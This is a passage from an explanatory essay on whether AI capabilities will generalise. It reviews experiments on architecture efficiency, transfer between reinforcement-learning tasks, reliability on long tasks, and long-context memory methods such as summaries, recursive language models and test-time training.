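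The extrapolation is long, and the exact factor depends heavily on the measured exponents. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to tune large transformers than large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also measures how well a model predicts text rather than which skills it has. One of its co-authors explained in the discussion of Millidge's essay that many improvements that make models more useful don't show up in that measure. But the main finding requires only that the exponents differ, and they did in the experiments.

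This precedent supports the break view in one respect, because much of what looked like steady improvement came from a single invention whose benefits grew as companies bought more computing. To show how misleading the usual measure can be, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of transformer every year and only makes it bigger. Its efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Fast progress in the past therefore doesn't guarantee that today's transformers will keep getting cheaper to train, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on new architectures.

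Supporters of the efficiency view can reply that the transformer did not give language models an ability that LSTMs could never have had, because according to the fitted curves, an LSTM could reach the same loss with enough computing. But the computing required soon exceeds what anyone can buy, and by that standard an improvement in efficiency can amount to a break. The next break might be hard to recognise, because a better architecture could look worse than the transformer until somebody trained it at great expense.

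### Spreading the cost over many users

If a skill costs $2 million to train and people use it 100 million times, training adds 2 cents to each use. *The data black hole at the center of AI* illustrates this with a hypothetical person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train that person, because they would be close to retirement before they started work and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do the reading in months and then work on millions of projects.

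Only the cost of training can be spread in this way. Ord and Epoch AI agree that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models think longer, and that thinking costs money every time the model is used. Epoch AI expects this cost to fall too, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year for a given level of capability. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

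The argument is much weaker for skills that few people share. Suppose one firm has its own way of handling insurance claims and would use the skill 20,000 times a year. If training cost $2 million, each use in the first year would cost $100. If the procedure changed every month and each change required new training at the same price, each version would serve about 1,700 claims, at about $1,200 each.

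The firm might spend less by training an existing model on its own tasks. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 an hour for reinforcement learning on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. Twenty hours would cost $2,000, and writing and checking 200 tasks at $200 each would cost $40,000. That comes to about $2 per claim if the procedure lasts a year, which many firms would gladly pay, and about $25 if it lasts a month. Preparing the tasks might also take a month, so a procedure that lasts only that long could be out of date before the model is trained.

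Firms may also refuse to share the data that would let an AI company spread the cost of training a skill across many customers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that AI companies now attract business customers by promising never to train on their data, because a firm's special knowledge often keeps it ahead of its competitors. The essay suggests that an AI company could buy the data at a very high price, or train a model that only the firm supplying the data could use. Exclusive training would protect the firm's advantage, but the firm would then have to pay the whole cost of training the skill.

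Forethought is nevertheless optimistic about common jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI could learn from about 300 years of experience. For a role that only one person holds, the AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice. Forethought expects this to work because it assumes that AI researchers will by then have invented a method that learns as efficiently as a person does. Its forecast therefore depends on the improvement that proponents of the break view consider necessary.

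In-context learning can handle the simpler local skills. The difficult cases are skills that are too deep to learn from an explanation and too local or short-lived to justify a training run. For example, a sales manager might spend three weeks working out why customers are rejecting a new product. By the time a supplier had built an environment to teach a model that skill, the firm would have moved on to another product.

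## Experiments on transfer from trained tasks to others

If training one skill costs $2 million, training 10,000 would cost $20 billion. But if each skill a company trained made the next one 0.1% cheaper, the same 10,000 would cost about $2 billion in total, and any number of further skills would add almost nothing. Much of the dispute therefore depends on transfer. Even a weak effect would let companies reach generality by training one skill after another, as long as it extended to every field. If practice with spreadsheets helps only with other spreadsheets, companies must pay close to full price for each new field.

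### What a clean test requires

In the ideal experiment, researchers train a model on field A, using data whose contents they know completely, and measure how its performance changes in field B, which the training data doesn't cover. They then repeat this with more training fields to see whether the variety improves performance in B. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT or Claude because the companies keep the weights private and don't disclose which training tasks they used. If a model improves in law, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from training on mathematics or on legal tasks.

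Academic researchers therefore use open models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. They can exclude field B from the added training, but the pretraining text already covers nearly every field, and developers such as Alibaba and Meta don't publish it. These experiments show whether further training in A improves a model's performance in B when the model has already been trained on a great deal of text about both.

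### The same task under a new rule

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared training a Meta model with 11 billion weights through RL and through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate worked answers.

One task was a card game in which the model must combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions included this rule. The other task was navigating a city. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use "left" and "right".

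| Task under the new rule | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in words | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in words, correct steps | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with pictures, correct steps | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

In every test, reinforcement learning (RL) improved performance under the new rule, while imitation through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced it. Still, the RL-trained model failed about 85% of the card games with the new values, so it had not mastered the general skill. The collapse in navigation after SFT may also overstate how much skill the model lost, because a model that keeps answering "northeast" when only "left" and "right" are allowed gets nearly everything wrong, even if it knows the way. RL also depended on SFT, working only after some SFT had taught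 the model to answer in a consistent format.

### From mathematics to other fields

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most that did well in mathematics had not improved in other fields. In a controlled experiment, they then trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, only on mathematics problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later trained the same model on problems from the same collection. The table gives scores before and after RL in both studies.

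| Test | Huan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
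| Recognising invented claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

Scores in programming and science rose in both experiments, although the added training contained neither. This is fairly good evidence that practice in mathematics helps with nearby fields. The 55-point gain in planning that Huan and colleagues measured is much less impressive than it looks. Before the added training, the same model scored 10.7 in one study and 54.3 in the other, so most of the gain must come from how they ran the test. One likely cause is that a model fresh from pretraining often fails to put its answer where the grading program can read it, and any training that fixes this will seem to improve its planning.

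*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) largely avoids this problem. The researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that the original model already answered in the right format. Its score rose from 83% to 88% after reinforcement learning, but did not improve after imitation alone. The gain is credible, though it is small and shows transfer only from one kind of mathematics to another.

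Cheng and colleagues also gave the same mathematics training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already been trained as a chat assistant. Qwen improved on eight of 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma on four, and both got worse on the rest. On a test of using software tools, Qwen fell from 30.9 to 22.7 and Gemma rose from 43.3 to 52.6. The comparison is not quite a fair test of transfer, because Gemma gained little mathematical skill to carry over. Its AIME 2024 score rose only from 25.9 to 28.4.

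Their explanation is that RL mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. When a strategy succeeds on the training problems, the model uses it more, including in other fields. The extra use helps if the strategy works there, but hurts if it displaces a better one. For example, working everything out at length might help with a planning puzzle but cause trouble when the user wants a two-line reply in a fixed format.

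Imitation did more damage than RL in both studies. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, SFT on a stronger model's solutions reduced the score for following instructions from 69.2 to 42.3. RL trains on the model's own attempts, so it changes the model less. When Huan and colleagues compared word choices before and after training, they found that RL had mainly made logical words such as "But" and "So" more likely. However, the model that Cheng and colleagues trained by imitation scored 63.0 on AIME 2024, against 33.1 for RL, and it also did better in science. The same model scored zero on HaluEval, which requires yes-or-no answers. Even guessing would score higher, so formatting must also explain some of the apparent forgetting.

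Transfer is also harder to identify when a stronger model is involved in training. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes experiments in which a small model wrote answers and a larger one, the teacher, guided its learning. The small model generally improved at mathematics even when all the prompts were about code or science, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the prompts. An improvement that looks like transfer from code to mathematics can therefore come from the teacher's own mathematical skill.

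Some skills hardly transferred. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 97% on a logic test only if it had trained on logic, while training on other subjects mostly left it near 30%. The order of training also mattered. A model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than one trained on science alone, but training on mathematics first and then science gave a gain of 2.5 points.

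*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) looks for the cause in the models' weights. If training on two fields pushes the weights in similar directions, training on one should help with the other. Questions about tables pushed the weights in much the same direction as science, logic and simulation. Mathematics and programming pushed against nearly every other field, and most strongly against each other. The paper suggests that models such as Qwen3 have already been trained on so much mathematics and code that further practice only refines those skills. If so, mathematics and programming, which have the cheapest exercises, may now be poor choices for teaching general reasoning.

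### Adding more kinds of task

More varied training problems helped in several experiments. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems and trained Qwen for the same number of steps. Programming improved, as expected, but the AIME 2024 score also rose to 46.2, compared with 33.1 after training on mathematics alone, and the planning score rose to 72.1, compared with 66.1. Tool use became slightly worse.

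*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones in four kinds of exercise, such as working out a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. Llama 3.1 8B improved more on mathematics tests with the artificial set, which was smaller but more varied.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test of variety in training tasks, in *RLVE*. They built 400 RL environments by hand, including sorting, Sudoku, integration and problems from programming competitions. They set 50 environments aside as a test and trained four small models, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Every increase in the number of training environments improved performance on the 50 test environments. The improvement came from variety rather than the amount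 of practice, because each environment has a program that can generate endless new problems.

This is the best direct evidence for the efficiency view in these studies, though the test conditions favored transfer. The same team designed the training environments and the 50 unfamiliar ones, and both sets are compact puzzles with answers that a program can check. Going from 1 training environment to 4 takes three new ones, while going from 16 to 256 takes 240, so if each expansion brought a similar gain, each of those 240 would have added far less on average than each of the first three.

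Zeng and colleagues also tested transfer to outside benchmarks, using a model with 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. They trained it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 more hours, and its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Another 3,600 hours of its original training had added only 0.49 points. Training on varied environments therefore helped a stalled model improve again, but the gain from 400 hand-built environments was modest, and the fields tested were still fairly close to the training tasks. Zeng and colleagues also tried having frontier models of the time build the environments, but people still had to do much of the work to keep the quality high.

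### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Even where RLVR clearly improves a model, researchers disagree about whether it teaches anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by letting models try each problem many times. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

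Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen from 10% to 45%, but given 256 attempts at each problem, it now solves only one instead of both.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across models with 7 to 32 billion weights, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than the RLVR-trained version did. In another experiment, RLVR raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts. Six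 RL methods gave similar results. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, increased the range of problems it could solve.

A lucky guess can produce a correct number, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, so luck doesn't explain the result. The evidence that the original model would have produced the same reasoning is weaker, because the statistical comparison of solutions used only two problems.

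They left open whether much longer training would change the outcome. According to Cheng and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025) found that it did, mainly on problems the original model had rarely solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary RLVR often fails to produce this improvement because the model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, which are the ones that would require a new approach. The paper recommends a curriculum in which easier problems prepare the model for harder ones.

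Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in the same experiment. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after RL on mathematics alone.

| Model and test | One attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| Qwen, programming contests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
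| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the fall in 2024 and the rise in 2025 are two problems each. The results on BoxNet, an unrelated reasoning task on which both models usually fail, are harder to dismiss. Training on mathematics greatly increased the share of BoxNet problems that the models could solve at all.

The training may not have taught the models a new strategy, though. If a model uses the right strategy once in 10,000 attempts, the strategy has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test with 1,024 attempts. If training makes it a hundred times more common, it will almost certainly appear, and the model will seem to have gained an ability. Cheng and colleagues also sorted the solutions to 240 questions by method. After RL, Qwen used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its solutions used a method that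 had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained one usually chose a faster binary search. Sixteen attempts are too few to prove that a method is new, because a method the original model used 2% of the time would usually not appear in them.

Where a strategy came from hardly matters to someone who wants the work done. Raising an assistant's success rate from one in 10,000 attempts to nine in ten makes a useless assistant valuable. The source matters more for the cost of training new skills. These results fit the earlier suggestion that RLVR is cheap only when pretraining has supplied the parts of a skill. Otherwise a company must first pay for easier exercises, worked examples or a stronger teacher model.

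### From short tasks to long ones

Transfer from short tasks to long ones needs separate treatment, because a model can know how to do every part of a job and still fail to finish it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*. The length it can manage with success rate *s* is therefore:

number of steps = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

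| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

LeCun's doubts about long tasks rest on this arithmetic, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite lesson from it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A rise in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it lets a model manage tasks ten times as long. After that, each doubling of length requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before, so progress can appear to slow on short tests while models are taking on much longer tasks.

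Real models' accuracy per step varies, so the researchers measured how it changes. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest of the seven Qwen and Gemma models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed at 99% would have had a 50% chance of getting through 69 turns without a mistake, but the best one, with 32 billion weights, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, even though the smaller ones could also do each step.

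Part of the decline came from the conversation getting longer. To look for other causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the earlier turns contained, the more new ones the model made. Models with more than 200 billion weights stayed almost perfect when the earlier answers were correct, but they too got worse when some were wrong. Pretraining teaches a model to favour the most likely continuation, which may be another mistake when the earlier turns are full of them.

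Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did not have this problem. The accuracy of Qwen's reasoning models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have taught them to aim for success instead of a plausible continuation. A simpler explanation is that they worked out each turn afresh without looking back at their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped ordinary models, which favours the simpler explanation. Ignoring earlier answers would be less useful on a real project, where later work depends on earlier work.

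The researchers also asked models to add up many numbers in a single reply. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not handle more than six. OpenAI's GPT-5 could handle 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Qwen3-Next, which combines ordinary attention with a different memory mechanism, did better than some larger models that use attention alone, which slightly supports the view that architecture matters.

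The experiment makes it hard to argue that failure on a long task proves an inability to reason. But the experiment gives the model a plan in which each step has one right answer. A long project can also fail because the plan is wrong, even if the model carries out every step perfectly.

Companies may already depend on this kind of transfer. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert notes that OpenAI trained Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, with the same RL methods as its earlier reasoning model. He infers that this training makes a model more reliable at each part of a long job, and that the model can do the whole job when it is given good instructions and left to run. He was somewhat pessimistic about training on the final result of whole projects, which would need attempts of 1 million to 100 million tokens, compared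 with 10,000 to 100,000 for the mathematics and coding problems of the time. His account of Deep Research rests on a short public description, but it would explain how a model trained on short tasks can do much longer ones.

Zeng and colleagues later trained models to sort lists of numbers and tested them on lists of various lengths, some more than five times as long as those in the easiest training set. A model that practised only on the easiest lists soon solved them all and stopped learning. When the researchers lengthened the lists as the model improved, it kept learning and did at least as well as a model trained on the whole range of test lengths from the start. The same approach should work wherever a company can make a task gradually longer, as it can with software, but it offers little help with Patel's election campaigns and court cases.

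### Size, breadth and the price of the next skill

The evidence for transfer is therefore fairly good among reasoning tasks that a program can check, and much weaker for other tasks. None of these studies shows that transfer grows with model size. Huan and colleagues thought size might matter, but across their 20 or so models, only the training method was consistently related to transfer. The four models that Zeng and colleagues used differed in their earlier training as well as in size. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models carry out a simple procedure for longer, but did not test how much training on one task helped with another. A proper test would give several sizes of one model family the same training until each had improved by the same amount, then compare their gains on other tasks.

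Transfer is also hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of their training and used them to predict the next 150. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning, so a company that can predict how more mathematics training will affect mathematics performance may still be unable to predict its effect on other tasks.

These experiments measure how well a model does in a field it has not practised. The efficiency view depends on the cost of teaching the next skill, and none of the experiments measures how much practice that would take. After training on 256 puzzles, a model might score no better in bookkeeping but need only a tenth as many bookkeeping exercises to become good at it. It might also start with a higher score and still need as many exercises as before. An AI company with several hundred environments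 could measure the practice needed by holding ten of them back from each new model's training, then counting how many attempts the model takes to master them.

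## Experiments on long contexts, memory and learning during use

When training on other tasks does not carry over to a new one, a model has to learn during use, and if its weights are frozen, it can do that only through its context window. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Millidge answered that models might fail to generalise and that nobody might solve continual learning either, though he thought this combination unlikely. Researchers have tried many remedies, from training on longer texts to building networks whose weights change as they process text, and only some of these remedies need a new architecture.

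### Why long inputs are hard

For every token it reads, a transformer stores a key and a value in each attention layer. The key works like an index entry, and the value holds the information to pass on. The network compares each new token with all the stored keys and draws mostly on the values whose keys match best. Reading *n* tokens therefore takes about *n*²/2 comparisons per layer, which is 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. The rest of the network's computation grows only in proportion to the length. As *LazyFlash* (2026) points out, attention takes a growing share of each training step as texts get longer.

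The stored keys and values, together called the KV cache, also fill memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each:

80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 330 kilobytes per token

The model's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, so a cache of 430,000 tokens would be bigger than the model. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), a company position paper, concludes from the cache's growth that a system that keeps learning must move information from stored tokens into its weights.

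Many newer models store less per token, but long contexts remain expensive. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of generating text on rented chips. Increasing the context window from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens multiplied the cost of each generated token by 3.6 for the open model GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6, and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

Models are also trained on few long inputs. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually pretrain on short stretches of text and then lengthen them in stages. Good long texts are also scarce. Most documents above 128,000 tokens in the paper's web collection were of low quality, so Tandon and colleagues turned to books. Amodei, in his remark to Patel, gave this mismatch between short training texts and long inputs as a reason for poor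 performance at long lengths. If he is right, longer training texts should help without any change to the network.

### How much performance falls

Frontier models can now find one planted sentence in a very long text, so researchers have moved to harder tests. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Across the models, the average score over lengths up to a million tokens was 24.3% lower than the average over lengths up to 128,000. The drop was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 8.5%, and was 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7 without reasoning. When a text was too long for a model's context window, the testers cut out the middle, so missing text may explain some of the largest drops.

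How far scores fell depended heavily on the skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 88 to 47 on finding the right one of several similar passages and from 75 to 31 on question answering, but it still scored 98 on in-context learning. That last score is encouraging for learning on the job, though in the in-context tests a model mostly sorts items into categories after reading many labelled examples, which is far from learning how a company works.

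Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, studied what, besides length, makes long texts difficult for language models. They collected 6,550 questions on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and marked the evidence needed for each answer, which typically made up less than 1% of the text. They also counted how many reasoning steps depended on earlier ones. To say which of two films came out first, for example, a model can look up the years in either order but must have both before comparing them. Scores fell sharply with length when the evidence was widely scattered, but stayed fairly stable when it was in one place. Doubling the number of dependent steps was associated with about as large a drop in scores as doubling the length. The step counts are rough, since two AI annotators agreed on them for only 66% of the questions.

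Difficulty also depends on how much of the text the model must use. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) compared tasks where the work stays constant as the text grows, tasks where it grows in proportion to the text, and tasks where the model must consider nearly every pair of entries. On the pairs task, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when the text was only 32,000 tokens long, about an eighth of its context window.

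Newer models still struggle with such tasks. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave models about 120,000 tokens of documents on 160 people and asked for the five who met several conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose context window holds about a million tokens, found exactly the right five 58% of the time.

### Longer training texts

The most conservative remedy is to train the same network on longer inputs, and the main obstacle is cost. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. *LazyFlash* leaves the forward pass unchanged and skips part of the attention computation in the backward pass. The speedup for whole training steps grew with input length, from 1.2 times at 8,000 tokens to 1.66 times at 32,000.

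Claude Opus 4.6's small decline shows that a frontier model can keep most of its performance in contexts of up to a million tokens. Anthropic has not published how it achieved this, so it's unclear how much came from longer training and how much from changes to the network.

### Summaries and notes

Another approach is to keep the context short. Belcak and colleagues let a model work until its context reached a set size, then told it to summarise its progress. Software around the model started a new session containing only the original task and the summary. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on programming, research and customer service tasks, with context limits from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens.

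Success rates changed by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points compared with keeping the whole history, and each model lost more than 2 points in at most 5 of 22 set-ups. The estimated cost fell by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8. In a more extreme version, the model updated a summary after every action and discarded everything else.

| Test | Model | Whole history | Summary after every action |
|---|---|---|---|
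| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 84.3% |

Most of these tasks were not very long. On the bug fixes, GPT-5.6 Sol's full history had a median length of 18,000 tokens, so most tasks needed no summary at the higher limits. The model's score still rose by 4.4 points at the highest limit, which suggests that differences of a few points can arise by chance. Summarizing after every action is a stricter test, and the losses there were also small.

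A summary always leaves something out. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and later has to report the result of one of them. No summary of limited size can hold every toss, but the model can find the result if the full record is kept in a file it can search. In their tests of this approach on long documents, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher than when it received the whole text at once. The largest gains probably come partly from documents that were too long for its 200,000-token window.

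Notes can also carry lessons from one task to the next. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan and Taylor (2026) had software turn each finished episode into written rules, then retrieve the relevant ones later. Success rates rose as the rules accumulated, while the same models without them did not improve. Mistral Large did better with rules collected by Claude Sonnet 5, and vice versa, so a company could change models without losing what the old one had learned. Tablan and Taylor work for The Memory Company, which has an interest in this result.

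Keeping all the notes in one file creates another long-context problem. If each of a thousand tasks left 200 tokens of lessons, the file would add 200,000 tokens to every request. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) therefore links notes in a graph and retrieves only related ones.

### A model that writes code to search its input

Zhang and colleagues extend the idea of an outside file. Their recursive language model stores the entire input as a variable in a Python programming session. The model receives only the input's length and a short sample. It then writes code to examine the rest, for example by splitting a list into a thousand pieces, sending each piece to another model for labelling, and counting the labels. The results stay in the Python session, so they don't fill the context window.

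The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question. The recursive system had an advantage over the summarising agent because it used GPT-5-mini for its extra calls, while the agent used the weaker GPT-5-nano for its summaries.

| Task and input length | GPT-5 alone | With summaries | Recursive, one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code, 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
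| Research questions, 6 to 11 million tokens | 0 (too long) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Labelling and counting entries, 131,000 tokens | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| Comparing pairs of entries, 32,000 tokens | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

These are large gains for a model whose weights did not change. But OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 64, 94 and 52 on the first three tasks once the researchers put the input in a file. Recursion made a decisive difference only on the pairs test, which had just 20 questions and on which OpenCode scored 4.8.

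Pham and colleagues later tried the recursive method with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each attempt could use up to 3 million tokens.

| Task | Reading directly | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Find the people who meet all conditions | 58% ($0.69) | 44% ($0.66) |
| Find memos that contradict the others | 44% ($1.17) | 92% ($7.23) |
| Trace a program through old results | 94% ($0.65) | 76% ($1.47) |
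| Find programs that do the same thing | 44% ($0.78) | 2% ($7.86) |
| Average | 60% ($0.82) | 53.5% ($4.30) |

On average, recursion cost about five times as much and did worse. A simpler agent with access to files and a command line averaged 68%. It solved every memo problem for $0.58, half the cost of reading the memos directly. Turning the memos into a table of relationships once and checking every claim against it takes much less work than searching again for each suspicious claim.

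In Zhang and colleagues' tests, three levels of recursion raised the score on pairs from 58 to 76. But *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tested deeper recursion with two open models and found redundant calls, long delays and rapidly growing token use.

Better models may need such software less. Pham and colleagues found that the best choice of software raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 0% to 38.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 60% to 68%. Developers can also train a model to use the software well. After training on 1,000 examples from unrelated fields, a small Qwen model's recursive performance improved by a median of 28%.

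### Small sets of weights for each user

None of the remedies described so far changes the model's weights during use. LoRA does, but it changes only a small set of weights added to the model. Transformer compares the size of one such set to a short phone video, so a company could store one for every customer.

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared this with keeping experience in the context. They gave a Qwen model with 9 billion weights a stream of 21 to 44 related tasks in each of four settings, such as a single code repository or database. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn from them, so any improvement came from earlier tasks.

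Without learning, the model succeeded in 28.8% of attempts on average. Keeping records of past attempts in the context raised this to 49.4%, more than any method that changed only the weights. Adding reinforcement learning on a LoRA raised it to 51.6%, but this gain of 2.2 points was small compared with the 20.6 points from context alone, and it required extra computation.

The records showed that with old attempts in its context, the model looked up less information and finished faster, but often failed to inspect the new problem or check its answer. Reinforcement learning partly corrected this. A few dozen tasks may also be too few to reveal the advantage of updating the weights, because old attempts at that many tasks still fit in the context, while attempts at thousands would not.

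Other researchers try to turn a text itself into weights. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026) converts text in pieces of about 1,000 tokens, and its method finds planted facts better than an earlier one. Its tests on realistic long documents used only about 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, which current models can easily read in full.

### Layers that learn while reading

A more radical design uses fast weights, which change with each stretch of text the model reads. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) attached a small memory network to a transformer. The memory changes most when the text is surprising, and it gradually discards old information. The Google researchers reported that the model worked on texts of more than 2 million tokens and found planted facts more accurately than the comparison models.

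Titans was published without its code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the system at small scale in *Titans Revisited*. Adding the memory improved its film recommendations, for example, but it still did worse on them than an established model. When they froze the transformer and let only the memory learn from new text, performance did not improve, perhaps because the frozen transformer could not use what the memory had stored. Their texts had at most 512 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about Titans at full size.

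*Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, extends the idea to several memories that change at different speeds. Its experimental model, Hope, has parts that change quickly to handle recent text and parts that change slowly to keep lasting knowledge. The researchers tested whether Hope could model language, find facts planted in text, and answer questions about medical records and scientific papers. None of these tests resembles months of work.

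Tandon and colleagues went furthest towards making learning while reading part of ordinary operation. Their network has normal attention over only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it adjusts some of its weights to predict those tokens better:

new weights = old weights − *η* × average gradient of the prediction error

The gradient measures how the error changes with each weight, and *η* sets the step size. Only the last quarter of the network's blocks change, and each of these also contains a frozen part to preserve what the network learned in pretraining.

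The network also needs special training for this. Let *W*₀ be the starting weights, *W*₁ the weights after the first update, and so on, and let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ be the errors on successive pieces of text:

Ordinary training reduces ℓ₁(*W*₀) + ℓ₂(*W*₀) + ℓ₃(*W*₀) + …

The new method reduces ℓ₁(*W*₀) + ℓ₂(*W*₁) + ℓ₃(*W*₂) + …

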